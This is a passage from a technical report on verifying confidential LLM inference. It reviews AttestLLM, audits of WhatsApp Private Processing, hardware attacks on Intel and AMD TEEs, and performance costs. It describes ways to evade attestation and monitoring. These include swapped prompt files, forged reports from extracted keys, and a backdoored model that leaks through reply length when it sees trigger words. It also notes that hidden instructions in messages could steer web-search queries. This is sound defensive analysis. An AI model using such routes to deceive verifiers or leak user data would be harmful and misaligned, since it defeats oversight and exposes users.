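| 1 | 100 | 0.875 | 0.569 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.263 | 0.0036 |
| 35 | 3,500 | 0.009 | about 3 in a billion |

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the strength of their method with four altered layers, but it is much weaker against one altered layer than this example suggests. Altering just one is quite realistic, because Dumford and Scheirer's backdoor needed changes to only one layer and a single bit flip affects only one. The method needs 35 rounds, or about 3,500 tokens, to bring the chance of missing such a change below 1%, and by then the client may have read several answers.

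AttestLLM secretly chooses which layers to check, and chooses again each round. Checking them in rotation would find a persistent change within eight rounds, but an attacker who knew the order could restore each layer just before its turn. The formula assumes a fresh choice each round and a change that stays in place throughout.

It also assumes that an altered layer always fails its check. The researchers retrained four layers of Llama 3 8B, and all four failed. They didn't test an edit as small as Tanveer's. Such an edit might leave the secret pattern intact, which would make the true miss probability higher than the table shows. Hashing the sampled layers would detect any change, but the checker would need a reference for the exact bytes in GPU memory after quantization.

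AttestLLM would need substantial changes to work on an inference server. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an eight-core Arm processor, where the checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token. They assume a trustworthy operating system and a hypervisor that watches the program's memory to make sure the sampled layers are the ones in use. A server would need an equally reliable way to read GPU memory without going through vLLM. Otherwise, an attacker inside vLLM could keep a clean copy of the weights and supply it during checks. An attacker who only edits the scores wouldn't need the copy, because the weights would be unchanged and every layer would pass.

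## What audits and published designs of deployed services show

WhatsApp's Private Processing depends on most of the mechanisms described so far, and two security companies have published long reviews of it. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them in transit. But a feature that summarises unread messages with a large language model needs the plain text, and the model needs server GPUs. Meta therefore runs the model in confidential VMs on AMD processors, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and the WhatsApp app doesn't send messages to a VM that fails attestation.

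Before sending a request, the app collects an anonymous token, which shows that the user is genuine without identifying them. Fastly, a network company, relays the encrypted request and removes the user's IP address. The token and the relay are meant to stop Meta from routing a chosen person's messages to a compromised machine. Meta's gateway then passes the request to a confidential VM called the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator sends the messages to a second VM, which runs the summarising model, and sends the summary to a third, where another model checks it against Meta's standards. Cloudflare, another network company, keeps a log of the software that Meta has released, and the app accepts only software whose log entry Cloudflare has signed.

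*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the system by six Trail of Bits consultants in February 2025. They had the source code and access to running machines, and they treated Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. They found 28 issues, eight of which they rated high severity. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings from a separate NCC Group review, which took 115 person-days in the first half of the same year. Trail of Bits did its review before the launch, so its findings are mistakes that a well-funded team made while building the service. They are not evidence that anyone exploited those mistakes.

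### Inputs outside the measurement

When a VM started, it read a disk image from the host containing settings, certificates and log signatures. One file on the disk set environment variables for a program inside the VM. Linux has an environment variable that makes a program load an extra library, so whoever controlled the host could have run their own code in the VM with full privileges. No measurement covered the disk, so the attestation report would still have matched. The gap resembles the unmeasured volume in the Contrast example, except that this file could bring in code as well as a template.

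Meta fixed this by restricting what the file can contain. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the VM now accepts only values made of safe characters and checks explicitly for dangerous variables. The VM treats the file as hostile input instead of measuring it, so the protection depends on how well the measured code checks the file.

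The host also supplied the ACPI tables, which an operating system reads at start-up to learn what hardware the machine has. These tables can include small programs that the kernel runs, but they weren't part of the initial VM memory that the processor hashes. A dishonest host could therefore have described an imaginary device whose start-up routine read or changed the VM's memory. Hess and colleagues confirmed this by using such a table to write a test value into a VM's memory.

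Meta replaced the boot loader with one that checks the tables. Trail of Bits reports that tampering with them now changes the measurement. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the change only as checks against corrupted tables.

NCC Group found another route through the host. The VM activated network interfaces that the hypervisor gave it, and private data could have left through one of them. None of Trail of Bits' 28 issues corresponds directly to this, which suggests that even a careful review of such a system can miss problems. In the current design, Meta has removed the network interfaces from the base system, and traffic enters and leaves the VM through a few controlled channels.

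A check can also be present and measured without having any effect. The VM was supposed to verify that files such as the model weights matched their log entries before the main service started. When Hess and colleagues altered one of the files, the verification program printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway because its start did not depend on the result. Users had no way to notice. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits recommends tests in which components deliberately misbehave, which would have caught many of the issues.

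One weakness concerned the digest itself. For a folder of private files, such as model weights or prompts, Meta sorted the files by name, hashed the contents of each one, and hashed the results together. With two files, the digest was

D = H(H(contents of file 1) || H(contents of file 2))

The formula for the digest D does not include file names. In an example from Hess and colleagues, a folder holds one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. Somebody renames the long-conversation prompt file to `ignored.json` and gives its old name to the short-conversation prompt file. The alphabetical order of the contents stays the same, so D does not change, but the server now uses the short-conversation prompt for long conversations. Packing the folder into a single archive and hashing the archive would include the names in the digest.

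The Trail of Bits report lists this issue as resolved in its summary but as unresolved in both the detailed entry and the list of fixes. In the detailed entry, Meta replies that private files contain no code and that internal reviews limit the risk. This addresses the worst case, in which a renamed file takes over the VM, but a swapped prompt can change an answer without containing any code.

### Evidence that the app accepted too easily

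Other high-severity issues involved how the app handled correctly signed reports. In the first, the app checked that the processor's firmware had recent enough security updates by requiring a minimum patch level in each AMD report. But the firmware itself fills in that number, so compromised old firmware could have entered a higher one.

AMD's certificates are a better source for the firmware's patch level than the report itself. The key that signs a report depends on both the chip and its patch level, and firmware at one level can derive the keys for lower levels but not for higher ones. AMD issues a certificate for each key, with the patch level written in it. If compromised firmware at level 3 produces a report that gives its level as 9, it can sign the report only with a key for level 3 or below, and that key's certificate shows the lower level. The app had the certificate but did not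 compare its patch level with the one in the report, an omission that NCC Group also found. The app now compares them.

The reports also contained no nonce from the app, so the app could not tell whether a report was fresh. Each report was correctly bound to the public key of the encrypted connection, but anyone who extracted the matching private key once could have kept presenting the same report from an ordinary computer, without further access to the VM. Trail of Bits points out that a single break-in is usually much easier than a lasting one. Each report now includes a random value that the app sends at the start of its connection, and Meta says the VM generates a new key pair for every connection request.

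The app also accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor, regardless of who owned it. Hess and colleagues note that signing keys extracted from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Even without such a key, an attacker could have bought a server, started WhatsApp's real image on it, and attacked the hardware away from Meta's guards and monitoring. Because the app did not require a nonce, a key obtained that way would have worked against WhatsApp users from then on.

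This issue is only partly resolved. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which should reveal if the company, or someone inside it, vouches for a chip known to be compromised. The log can't show where a chip is or who has opened the case. To cover those gaps, Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures with numbered seals, outside inspectors, and a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the machine, which would erase the key that marks it as Meta's. Meta says a future architecture will give cryptographic proof of a host's identity.

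The VM switched the GPU into confidential-computing mode but did not request or verify its attestation report, so a device that pretended to be a GPU in that mode could have recorded the data and passed the work to a real GPU. The VM now checks the report against NVIDIA's reference values, accepts only the firmware versions that Meta uses, and shuts down if a check fails. These checks can't add protection that the hardware lacks, and Meta acknowledges that when a model needs several H100-generation GPUs, the direct links between them are unencrypted.

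### What remains open, and the present design

By the end of the fix reviews, Meta had resolved 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. NCC Group counted 16 of its 21 findings as fixed. Meta accepted the risk of four others, and the remaining finding, a low-risk one, was pending planned development.

The issues that Meta left open are rated low or informational, but one of them shows how a harmful model could work inside a sound VM. Encryption hides the content of a reply, but not its approximate length. Somebody at Meta could train a model to write much longer replies whenever a conversation contains certain words, and watch the size of the encrypted traffic. The measurements would still match, because the harmful model would be the one that was logged. Meta considers the impact low because this would reveal little and would not identify the user.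 Padding replies to a few standard lengths would make it harder, but would increase traffic.

The October 2026 design deals with several of the gaps between start-up and use. The VM loads each application container once, at boot, and has to restart to load another version. Old versions of the base system expire after some weeks, and old models after some months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. To check these dates, the VM needs a clock that the host can't change. It gets the time from an authenticated network source at boot and then relies on a counter in the AMD processor that the hypervisor can't influence.

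The log also covers items that a weight hash or an image digest would leave out, including system prompts, integrity-check thresholds, and a cache of what Meta calls LLM runtime kernels. The kernels are presumably compiled GPU routines, in which case logging them addresses the risk that somebody replaces compiled code on an unmeasured disk.

The approved software can now send some data out. If a user has web search on and a question needs current information, a model in the VM writes a search query, and the VM sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits this to five queries of 100 characters per prompt, does not attach the user's identity, and shows the user the exact queries. Even so, 500 characters are enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. In its threat model, Meta states that features built on the system share no data with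 anyone else, and concludes that hidden instructions in a message can't expose anything. That can't be quite right for a feature with web search, and in the same document Meta cites the risk of such instructions as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

### What a matching measurement tells an outsider

When the WhatsApp app accepts a report, it has confirmed that the VM runs software whose digest is in the log. Cloudflare's signature shows only that Cloudflare recorded the digest, not that it examined the software. How much anyone outside Meta can learn about the software depends on what they can get besides the digest.

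| What outsiders have | What they can establish | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A digest in a public log | Clients reach only software that the operator has logged | What the software does |
| The digest and the binary image | How the software behaves when they run it or take it apart | That they haven't overlooked a small harmful change |
| The image and source code that doesn't rebuild exactly | What the developers appear to have intended | That the image came from this source code |
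| The image and source code with a reproducible build | That the image came from this source code | That reviewers understood the code, and that the compiler is sound |

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code with the same instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical output. Most software isn't built this way by default. A compiler may insert the date or the name of a folder, list files in whatever order the disk returns them, or behave differently in its next version. Any of these differences completely changes the digest, and someone comparing only the digests can't tell whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a backdoor. Developers who want reproducible builds have to specify all these details in advance.

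The WhatsApp case shows why the effort may be worthwhile. At the time of Trail of Bits' review, somebody at Meta compiled the VM's firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. The firmware compares the hash of the Linux kernel with an expected 32-byte value. Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer, during a legitimate update, replaces the firmware with a version that compares only the first four bytes. Meta logs the new firmware's digest because everyone expects the digest to change after an update. The firmware passes all ordinary tests because the genuine kernel still matches.

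The engineer can then look for a harmful file whose hash begins with the same four bytes. That takes about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on ordinary computers, while matching the full hash would take an infeasible 2^256. The attestation report would still show the digest that Meta approved, so an outsider could find the change only by noticing a few altered instructions in a binary. With a reproducible build, the outsider could compile the published source code, get a different digest, and know that something was wrong without having to find the altered instructions.

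This is the other issue that Trail of Bits rated high severity and Meta has only partly resolved. Meta now builds its software automatically and records which version of the source each image came from. Meta says more than one party also has to review changes. These measures make it much harder for a single engineer to do what the scenario describes. They do less for someone who distrusts Meta, because Meta itself produces the record of where each image came from. Meta told the auditors that it was working to make its builds easier to reproduce.

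Meta also limits access to the images. It releases binaries, lists of withdrawn software and machine identities only to "eligible researchers", who can inspect them and run them under conditions close to production. It can delay releasing an image, typically for up to 90 days, if the image contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced. Models and system prompts remain private. At the time of the audit, Meta planned to show private files to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements, which may prevent the reviewers from publishing what they find.

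The WhatsApp app, which Meta supplies, acts as both verifier and relying party in the terms of RFC 9334. It contains the trusted keys, the minimum patch levels and the rules for accepting a report. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that its source code isn't public, although Meta considers it available because anyone can reverse-engineer the app, which would require a lot of work. They conclude that users have to trust Meta not to put harmful behaviour into closed-source software, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so the users' protection against collusion is the damage to the companies' reputations if it were discovered.

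### How a transparency log can fail

A transparency log is a public list that its keeper can add to but shouldn't be able to alter. If clients accept only attested software that appears in the log, the operator can't secretly run a special version for one customer, because it has to put that version where others can find it. Trail of Bits judged WhatsApp by a standard it calls "eventual transparency", under which harmful software may run for a while if somebody is likely to discover it later.

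That only works if the client checks the right log. Cloudflare keeps several for Meta, and the app originally accepted an entry from any of them, including test logs that nobody monitored. An engineer could have entered a harmful image in a test log and served it to users. The app now requires the name of the expected log. The signatures also had no expiry date, so the app would have kept accepting old images with known flaws. Trail of Bits rated the missing expiry date informational, while NCC Group listed it among its three most notable findings. NCC Group's assessment seems more appropriate, since the danger grows each time a researcher publishes a flaw in an old version.

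Cloudflare, which keeps WhatsApp's log, could also cheat. The log is a series of numbered, signed and dated entries with no cryptographic link between them. Hess and colleagues point out that Cloudflare could show one person a digest under a given entry number and later show someone else a different digest under the same number, both with valid signatures. To discover this, the two people would have to compare every entry. If each edition of the list of withdrawn software has its own entry, one every three hours, that list alone would add 2,920 entries a year.

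They suggest linking each entry to the one before it. If D(n) is the log's digest after entry n, and T(n+1) is the next item, then

D(n+1) = H(D(n) || T(n+1))

This is the same extend rule, applied to a log instead of a register. Two people who have the same latest digest must have the same history, so they only need to compare that digest. If the keeper maintains two versions of the log, the digests differ from the first false entry onwards.

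Checking that one item is in such a chain still means replaying everything after it. A Merkle tree avoids this, using the same structure as the dm-verity tree. With four items whose digests are a, b, c and d, the log publishes the root

R = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

To show that b is in the log, the keeper supplies a and H(c || d). The client computes H(a || b), hashes it together with H(c || d), and checks that the result equals R. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a proof in a log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that a newer root covers every entry an older root did, in the same order.

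According to a footnote in the October 2026 white paper, WhatsApp's log isn't a Merkle tree. When Trail of Bits raised the issue, Meta replied that cheating would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that later versions would rely on cryptographic checks instead of trust in a third party. Even with a Merkle tree, the log's operator could show different roots to different people, so somebody has to collect and compare the roots. WhatsApp helps somewhat by letting users turn on reports that record the attestation evidence and Cloudflare's signature for every VM that handled their data, which they can then give to a researcher. The reports are off by default, and if few people use them, an attack on one person would probably leave no evidence outside Meta and Cloudflare.

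### Who can inspect and vouch for other services

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, to give outsiders more to inspect. When Apple announced the service in June 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it. Later that year, it released the source code of some security-critical components and a tool that runs the images on a Mac. Researchers could therefore examine the binaries without any special agreement, although they couldn't rebuild a whole image from part of its source. Apple also designs the processors, writes the client software and runs the log. WhatsApp's design divides these jobs among AMD, NVIDIA, Cloudflare, Fastly and Meta, so more companies can make a mistake, but more would also have to take part in a deliberate deception.

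Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, in November 2025. NCC Group also reviewed this system and concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. This meaningfully protects against a rogue employee or an intruder, but it is weaker than what WhatsApp aims for, because outsiders have to trust Google and can't inspect the system themselves.

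The confidential inference design that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 was a research proposal, not a finished service. In it, a small trusted program handles the decrypted data and accepts only signed code, so the company that controls the signing decides which code is approved. OpenPCC, an open-source project that the company Confident Security released in November 2025, instead publishes its code for anyone to read and adapt. This helps a client of a particular service only if the operator also publishes any changes and makes the build reproducible. Otherwise, the service could be running code that differs from the public version without the client knowing.

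### Certifying properties of private software

All of these approaches assume that someone outside the company eventually gets to see the software. Companies have reasons to refuse, especially for model weights and system prompts. Property-based attestation could address this by showing the client that the software has a certain property, such as containing no code that writes prompts to disk, without revealing anything else about it. In the form proposed in October 2026, the auditor is an attested program that certifies the property without disclosing what it examined.

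A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. The auditor's developers publish its source code with a reproducible build, so that anyone can calculate its measurement, m.
2. The auditor runs in a TEE, and the operator gives it the private software X.
3. The auditor tests X for the property P. The hardware vouches for a statement containing m, H(X), P and the result, and the auditor discards X.
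4. When a client later connects to the service, the server's attestation report includes H(X). The client checks that the same digest appears in the auditor's statement, and that m is the measurement of an auditor it trusts.

The client no longer has to take the operator's word about X or rely on a human reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement. Instead, it has to trust the auditor program and whoever wrote the definition of P. It also depends more heavily on the hardware, because someone with an extracted signing key, who in an ordinary design can forge a report about which software is running, could also forge the audit here.

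The value of a certificate depends on the property it certifies. An auditor could reliably confirm that a weight file contains only numbers, that a chat template is identical to the developer's, or that a program's configuration permits connections to only three addresses. The auditor could not reliably decide whether an arbitrary program ever leaks a user's text. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program, so an auditor has to reject some harmless programs, miss some harmful ones, or require developers to write in a restricted style that is easier to analyse.

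Models are even harder to audit. To look for the reply-length trick, an auditor could run WhatsApp's private model on conversations with and without words from a list of sensitive terms and compare the lengths of the replies. This test would miss a model that reacts to a word not on the list. With scanners as weak as Tanveer's, a certificate that a model has no backdoor would mean little at present. To catch a compiler backdoor like Chen and colleagues', the auditor would also need to examine the compiled model on the same kind of hardware as the server.

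An operator could also submit slightly different versions until one passes. Each of the auditor's statements would be accurate, but a client who saw only the last statement would not know about the earlier failures. Recording every attempt in a transparency log would reveal them, and the software could stay private because the log would need to contain only digests and results.

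## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that signs the reports

Every check described so far relies on a signature made with a private key inside the processor. Someone who copies that key can use an ordinary computer to write and sign a report with the approved values in MRTD, the runtime registers and MRCONFIGID, along with the client's nonce and the public key of their own TLS connection. The client's verifier finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected digests. The client then sends the question about the rental contract to a machine with no memory encryption, running whatever model and template the attacker likes.

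Intel's TDX protects whole VMs, while its older SGX technology protects single programs. Reports from both rely on a small Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave, whose key certifies the keys that sign individual reports. In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted this key from a server and used it to certify a signing key of their own. They could then sign any TDX or SGX report they wanted.

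### What a tap on the memory bus can reveal

The memory bus carries data between a processor and its memory chips. A confidential VM's data is encrypted on the bus, so somebody who taps the wires should learn very little. Chuang and colleagues built a tap, called an interposer, for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and projects that rely on TEEs have often argued that such attacks need an expensive laboratory.

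The root cause is deterministic memory encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. Suppose one address always holds either "yes" or "no", which encrypt to 7F and C2. An attacker who works out which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer at that address without the encryption key. The researchers used such repetitions to recover Intel's certification key.

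The server was fully updated and Intel's attestation service gave it the best available status, so even a client that insisted on the latest firmware would have accepted the forged reports.

Intel can't easily go back to stronger encryption. Its earlier SGX chips for personal computers used non-deterministic encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted 1 TB for servers. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, so the old limit would rule out most language models. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can change the encryption in current chips.

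The AMD result is narrower. AMD's newest server processors hide a VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from somebody who taps the bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM. Those keys belonged to a program in the VM, not to AMD's secure processor, so they wouldn't be enough to forge a report. Stealing such keys could still do harm on an inference server that binds its reports to a long-lived connection key, the weakness that Gu and colleagues analysed.

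The team also got past NVIDIA's check without breaking a GPU. They attacked two applications that use dstack, the software for confidential containers that Yang and colleagues built on. One was a front end for a language model. Using forged TDX reports, the researchers passed off a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and the applications ran with no TEE protection. A client that lets the VM check the GPU, as in CORDE, would presumably have the same problem, because an attacker could forge a TDX report for a checking program that never ran.

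Two attacks published a few weeks earlier worked on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Device | Targets | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive, under $1,000 | Intel SGX | The key that signs SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active, under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including writing to it on SGX |
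| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel's certification key, and keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

WireTap, like TEE.fail, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the WireTap device as passive, meaning it only listens. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that also redirects memory accesses. KU Leuven says this device bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the same researchers.

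The ability to write to protected memory may be more worrying for attestation than the ability to read it. An attacker who can alter the memory doesn't need to forge anything, because they can change it after the client has checked a true report.

The example server's memory generation determines which of the three attacks applies to it. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. TDX servers use later processors with DDR5, so only the TEE.fail attack affects them. Older AMD servers with DDR4 are still exposed to Battering RAM.

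### When "out of scope" is a fair answer

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel repeated that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

That is a reasonable answer for some clients. Suppose a small company serves a model from a confidential VM rented from a large cloud provider, and the client distrusts the small company. The company's staff can't get near the hardware, so they can't attach anything to the memory bus. The client has to trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings and not help the company cheat, but many clients already do.

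That answer is poor if the operator owns the server. The client wants to check the operator, who can open the case and attack the hardware with equipment that costs less than many single server components. Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres whose operator provides the physical security, but Chuang and colleagues found that many deployed applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain projects even let anyone join with a machine anywhere, provided it passes attestation.

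*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, describes background checks, access audits and similar precautions as administrative rather than cryptographic controls. It presents TEEs as a way to replace the operator's policies with a boundary that hardware enforces. If physical attacks are out of scope, though, security still depends partly on locked doors and staff vetting.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing includes an attacker who has physical access to the host and may even remove the GPU. It excludes more sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. But the GPU relies on a confidential VM for its keys and configuration, and the makers of the processors that run such VMs don't promise to withstand an attacker with physical access to the host.

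The vendors don't apply the exclusion rigidly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes a physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on the secure processor. AMD says the attack falls outside its threat model but offers firmware updates against it. This suggests that what a vendor fixes depends partly on how hard the fix is, since updating firmware is much easier than redesigning the memory encryption.

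### Accepting only known machines

Because a patch can't fix current chips, some services have begun to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed TEE.fail, deployments seemed to move towards evidence that the hardware sits in a secure cloud site. A stricter version accepts reports only from a list of individual processors in guarded sites. Several blockchain projects are adopting both measures.

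An allow-list works because the certificate behind a report identifies the chip. Suppose a service runs on 500 of the million existing processors of an accepted type. If its verifier accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can use a key extracted from any of the million, whereas the allow-list limits the attacker to keys from the 500. The list doesn't stop a technician who works in the guarded building from extracting a key, and it doesn't help if the key was extracted before the machine arrived there.

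A list of machines at well-guarded sites requires the client to trust whoever decides which sites qualify and updates the list as machines fail or move. If the operator keeps the list, the client relies on the party it wanted to check. Meta published a list of WhatsApp machines in response to the finding that the app accepted any genuine AMD processor. That list has this weakness, although publishing it makes a false entry easier to expose. If a cloud company keeps the list, the client has to trust that company, and an honest operator with a few servers of its own may struggle to get them listed. An outside inspector could vouch for small operators too, but would visit only occasionally, leaving the machines unchecked between visits.

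### Flaws that need no physical access

Guards also can't stop a software attack, and the vendors can't call one out of scope when it comes from the host. In the most serious such attack of 2026, Shen and Qin (2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) used only software to recover the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its signing keys. Milan is the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

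The rule that older firmware can't derive newer firmware's keys, on which the fix to WhatsApp's patch-level check relies, comes from a chain of hashes. Each piece of firmware has a version number v from 0 to 255, and the chip contains a secret root seed. For one layer of firmware, the chain of secrets is

s(255) = root seed

s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

Firmware at version 9 works with s(9), which the chip reaches after 246 hashes. Six more hashes give s(3). Firmware at version 3 would have to reverse six hashes to get back to s(9), which nobody knows how to do. But someone with the root seed can compute every value in the chain and so can sign a report for any version, including the newest.

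AMD told Shen and Qin in April that it saw no need for action, because their attack has to start from an earlier flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that firmware from 2021 onwards mitigated that flaw. This doesn't really answer the finding, because anyone who controls the host can reinstall firmware from before the fix, extract the seed, and then forge reports that show current firmware. The chain of keys was meant to protect clients from this rollback.

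A client can't detect the forgery by requiring a higher version number. It could refuse all reports from Milan processors, or accept reports only from machines whose whole history it trusts. AMD also lets cloud companies supply their own signing keys to its chips, but the chip's own key protects these keys during delivery, so they are no safer. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one Milan model and don't claim it works on later generations.

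Ordinary patching worked better for other flaws. Google and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report one flaw that let the host take over a confidential VM completely and four that leaked the module's own memory. The module had grown by 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0, largely to support moving a running VM between machines and running VMs inside one another. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

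AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw, found by researchers at ETH Zurich, that let a host administrator undermine the integrity of a confidential VM. AMD rates its severity 5.9 out of 10, while Shen and Qin say it enables practical end-to-end attacks. AMD released the main server patches in November and December 2025, which gave operators about four months to update before it published the flaw in April 2026.

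Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns a side channel that lets a malicious host infer data from a confidential VM by observing which parts of memory its programs use. Intel leaves the defence to software inside the VM, which has to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. That could be difficult for an inference server. A tokenizer, for example, normally looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, so its memory accesses depend on what the client wrote.

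| Published in 2026 | Technology | Attacker needs | Possible result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Intel TDX | Control of the host | Full control of a confidential VM | Fixed in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 |
| April | Intel TDX | Control of the host | Inferences about private data | Left to software inside the VM |
| April | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator rights on the host | Loss of the VM's integrity | Firmware updates, mostly from late 2025 |
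| May | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan | Control of the host | Forged reports for any firmware version | 2021 fix for the first step, no new fix for extraction of the seed |
| August | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access | Code execution on the secure processor | Firmware updates, mostly from late 2025 |

A patch protects clients only if their verifiers reject unpatched servers. For the routing flaw, AMD lists the lowest version number that a verifier should accept for each processor family. Intel's reports also include version numbers for the components the client relies on. A verifier that still uses a minimum from before the patch would accept an unpatched server, and the digests of vLLM and its settings would match their expected values.

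### What NVIDIA's closed firmware hides

Google's reviewers had the source code of the TDX module, though not of MCHECK, an Intel component that checks the platform's configuration. Outsiders examining NVIDIA's GPU protection have much less information. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, pieces together how it works from patents, talks, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

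One experiment tested the barrier that should keep the host out of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. The researchers read all 4,194,304 positions in the register space with confidential-computing mode off and then on. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% with the mode off to about 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. This is good evidence that the barrier blocks most access. But NVIDIA doesn't document what the registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those 1,042 positions expose anything that matters, and they ask NVIDIA to explain them.

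They also identified six routes by which data moves between the confidential VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the commands but leave most of the metadata readable. A malicious host could follow the status of commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the unprotected fields. On another route, the time a transfer takes reveals something about its size. None of the leaks the researchers describe includes a prompt or a weight. The researchers reported all of these leaks to NVIDIA.

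They mark both confidentiality and integrity as unknown for one of the six routes. That route carries the operations of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and the CUDA software that controls it is closed-source. vLLM depends on CUDA to send work to an NVIDIA GPU, so this route matters most to the client of a hosted model.

The firmware inside the GPU is closed too. An NVIDIA talk attributes attestation to one of the chip's internal processors, the company's patents attribute it to another, and the researchers couldn't observe which is right. They argue that the answer doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but everyone outside NVIDIA could miss a flaw in either one. Their machine didn't support the protected mode across several GPUs, so they tested only one GPU at a time, although the largest models need many.

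## Costs and limits in cloud and multi-tenant deployments

Serving a model inside a confidential VM usually reduces throughput, the number of tokens the server generates per second across all users. Published measurements of the loss range from under 1% to almost 40%, because each team tested a different mix of hardware, software and traffic.

Phala, a confidential computing provider, tested vLLM in a TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but serving throughput fell by 13% to 28% on most of the models tested. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance on the same GPU. Confidential.ai's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives both very low and very high figures, depending on how the operator configures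 the server program. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a research prototype on the older H100. The prototype appears from its description to be unrelated to Confident Security's OpenPCC.

| Tester | GPU and server program | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | B300, vLLM | Qwen3.6-27B, steady generation | 13% |
| Phala | B300, vLLM | Gemma-4-26B, which uses part of its network for each token | 28% |
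| Phala | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request a second | 1% |
| NVIDIA | B300, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
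| OpenPcc | One H100, vLLM | Llama-3 8B, answers of 128 tokens | 4% (median) |

Only two of the 14 combinations in NVIDIA's own table reached its "up to" figure of 98%, and the slowest ran at 92.5%. Phala's B300 figures come from single runs on borrowed machine time, and most of Confidential.ai's vary by about two percentage points from run to run, so small differences between rows mean little. All three companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing.

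### Why the figures differ

A confidential VM hides its memory from all devices, including the GPU, so the driver has to encrypt data and place it in a shared buffer for the GPU to copy and decrypt. On the B300, this cut the rate of transfers to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. An access barrier protects data inside the GPU without further encryption, so computation there hardly slows down.

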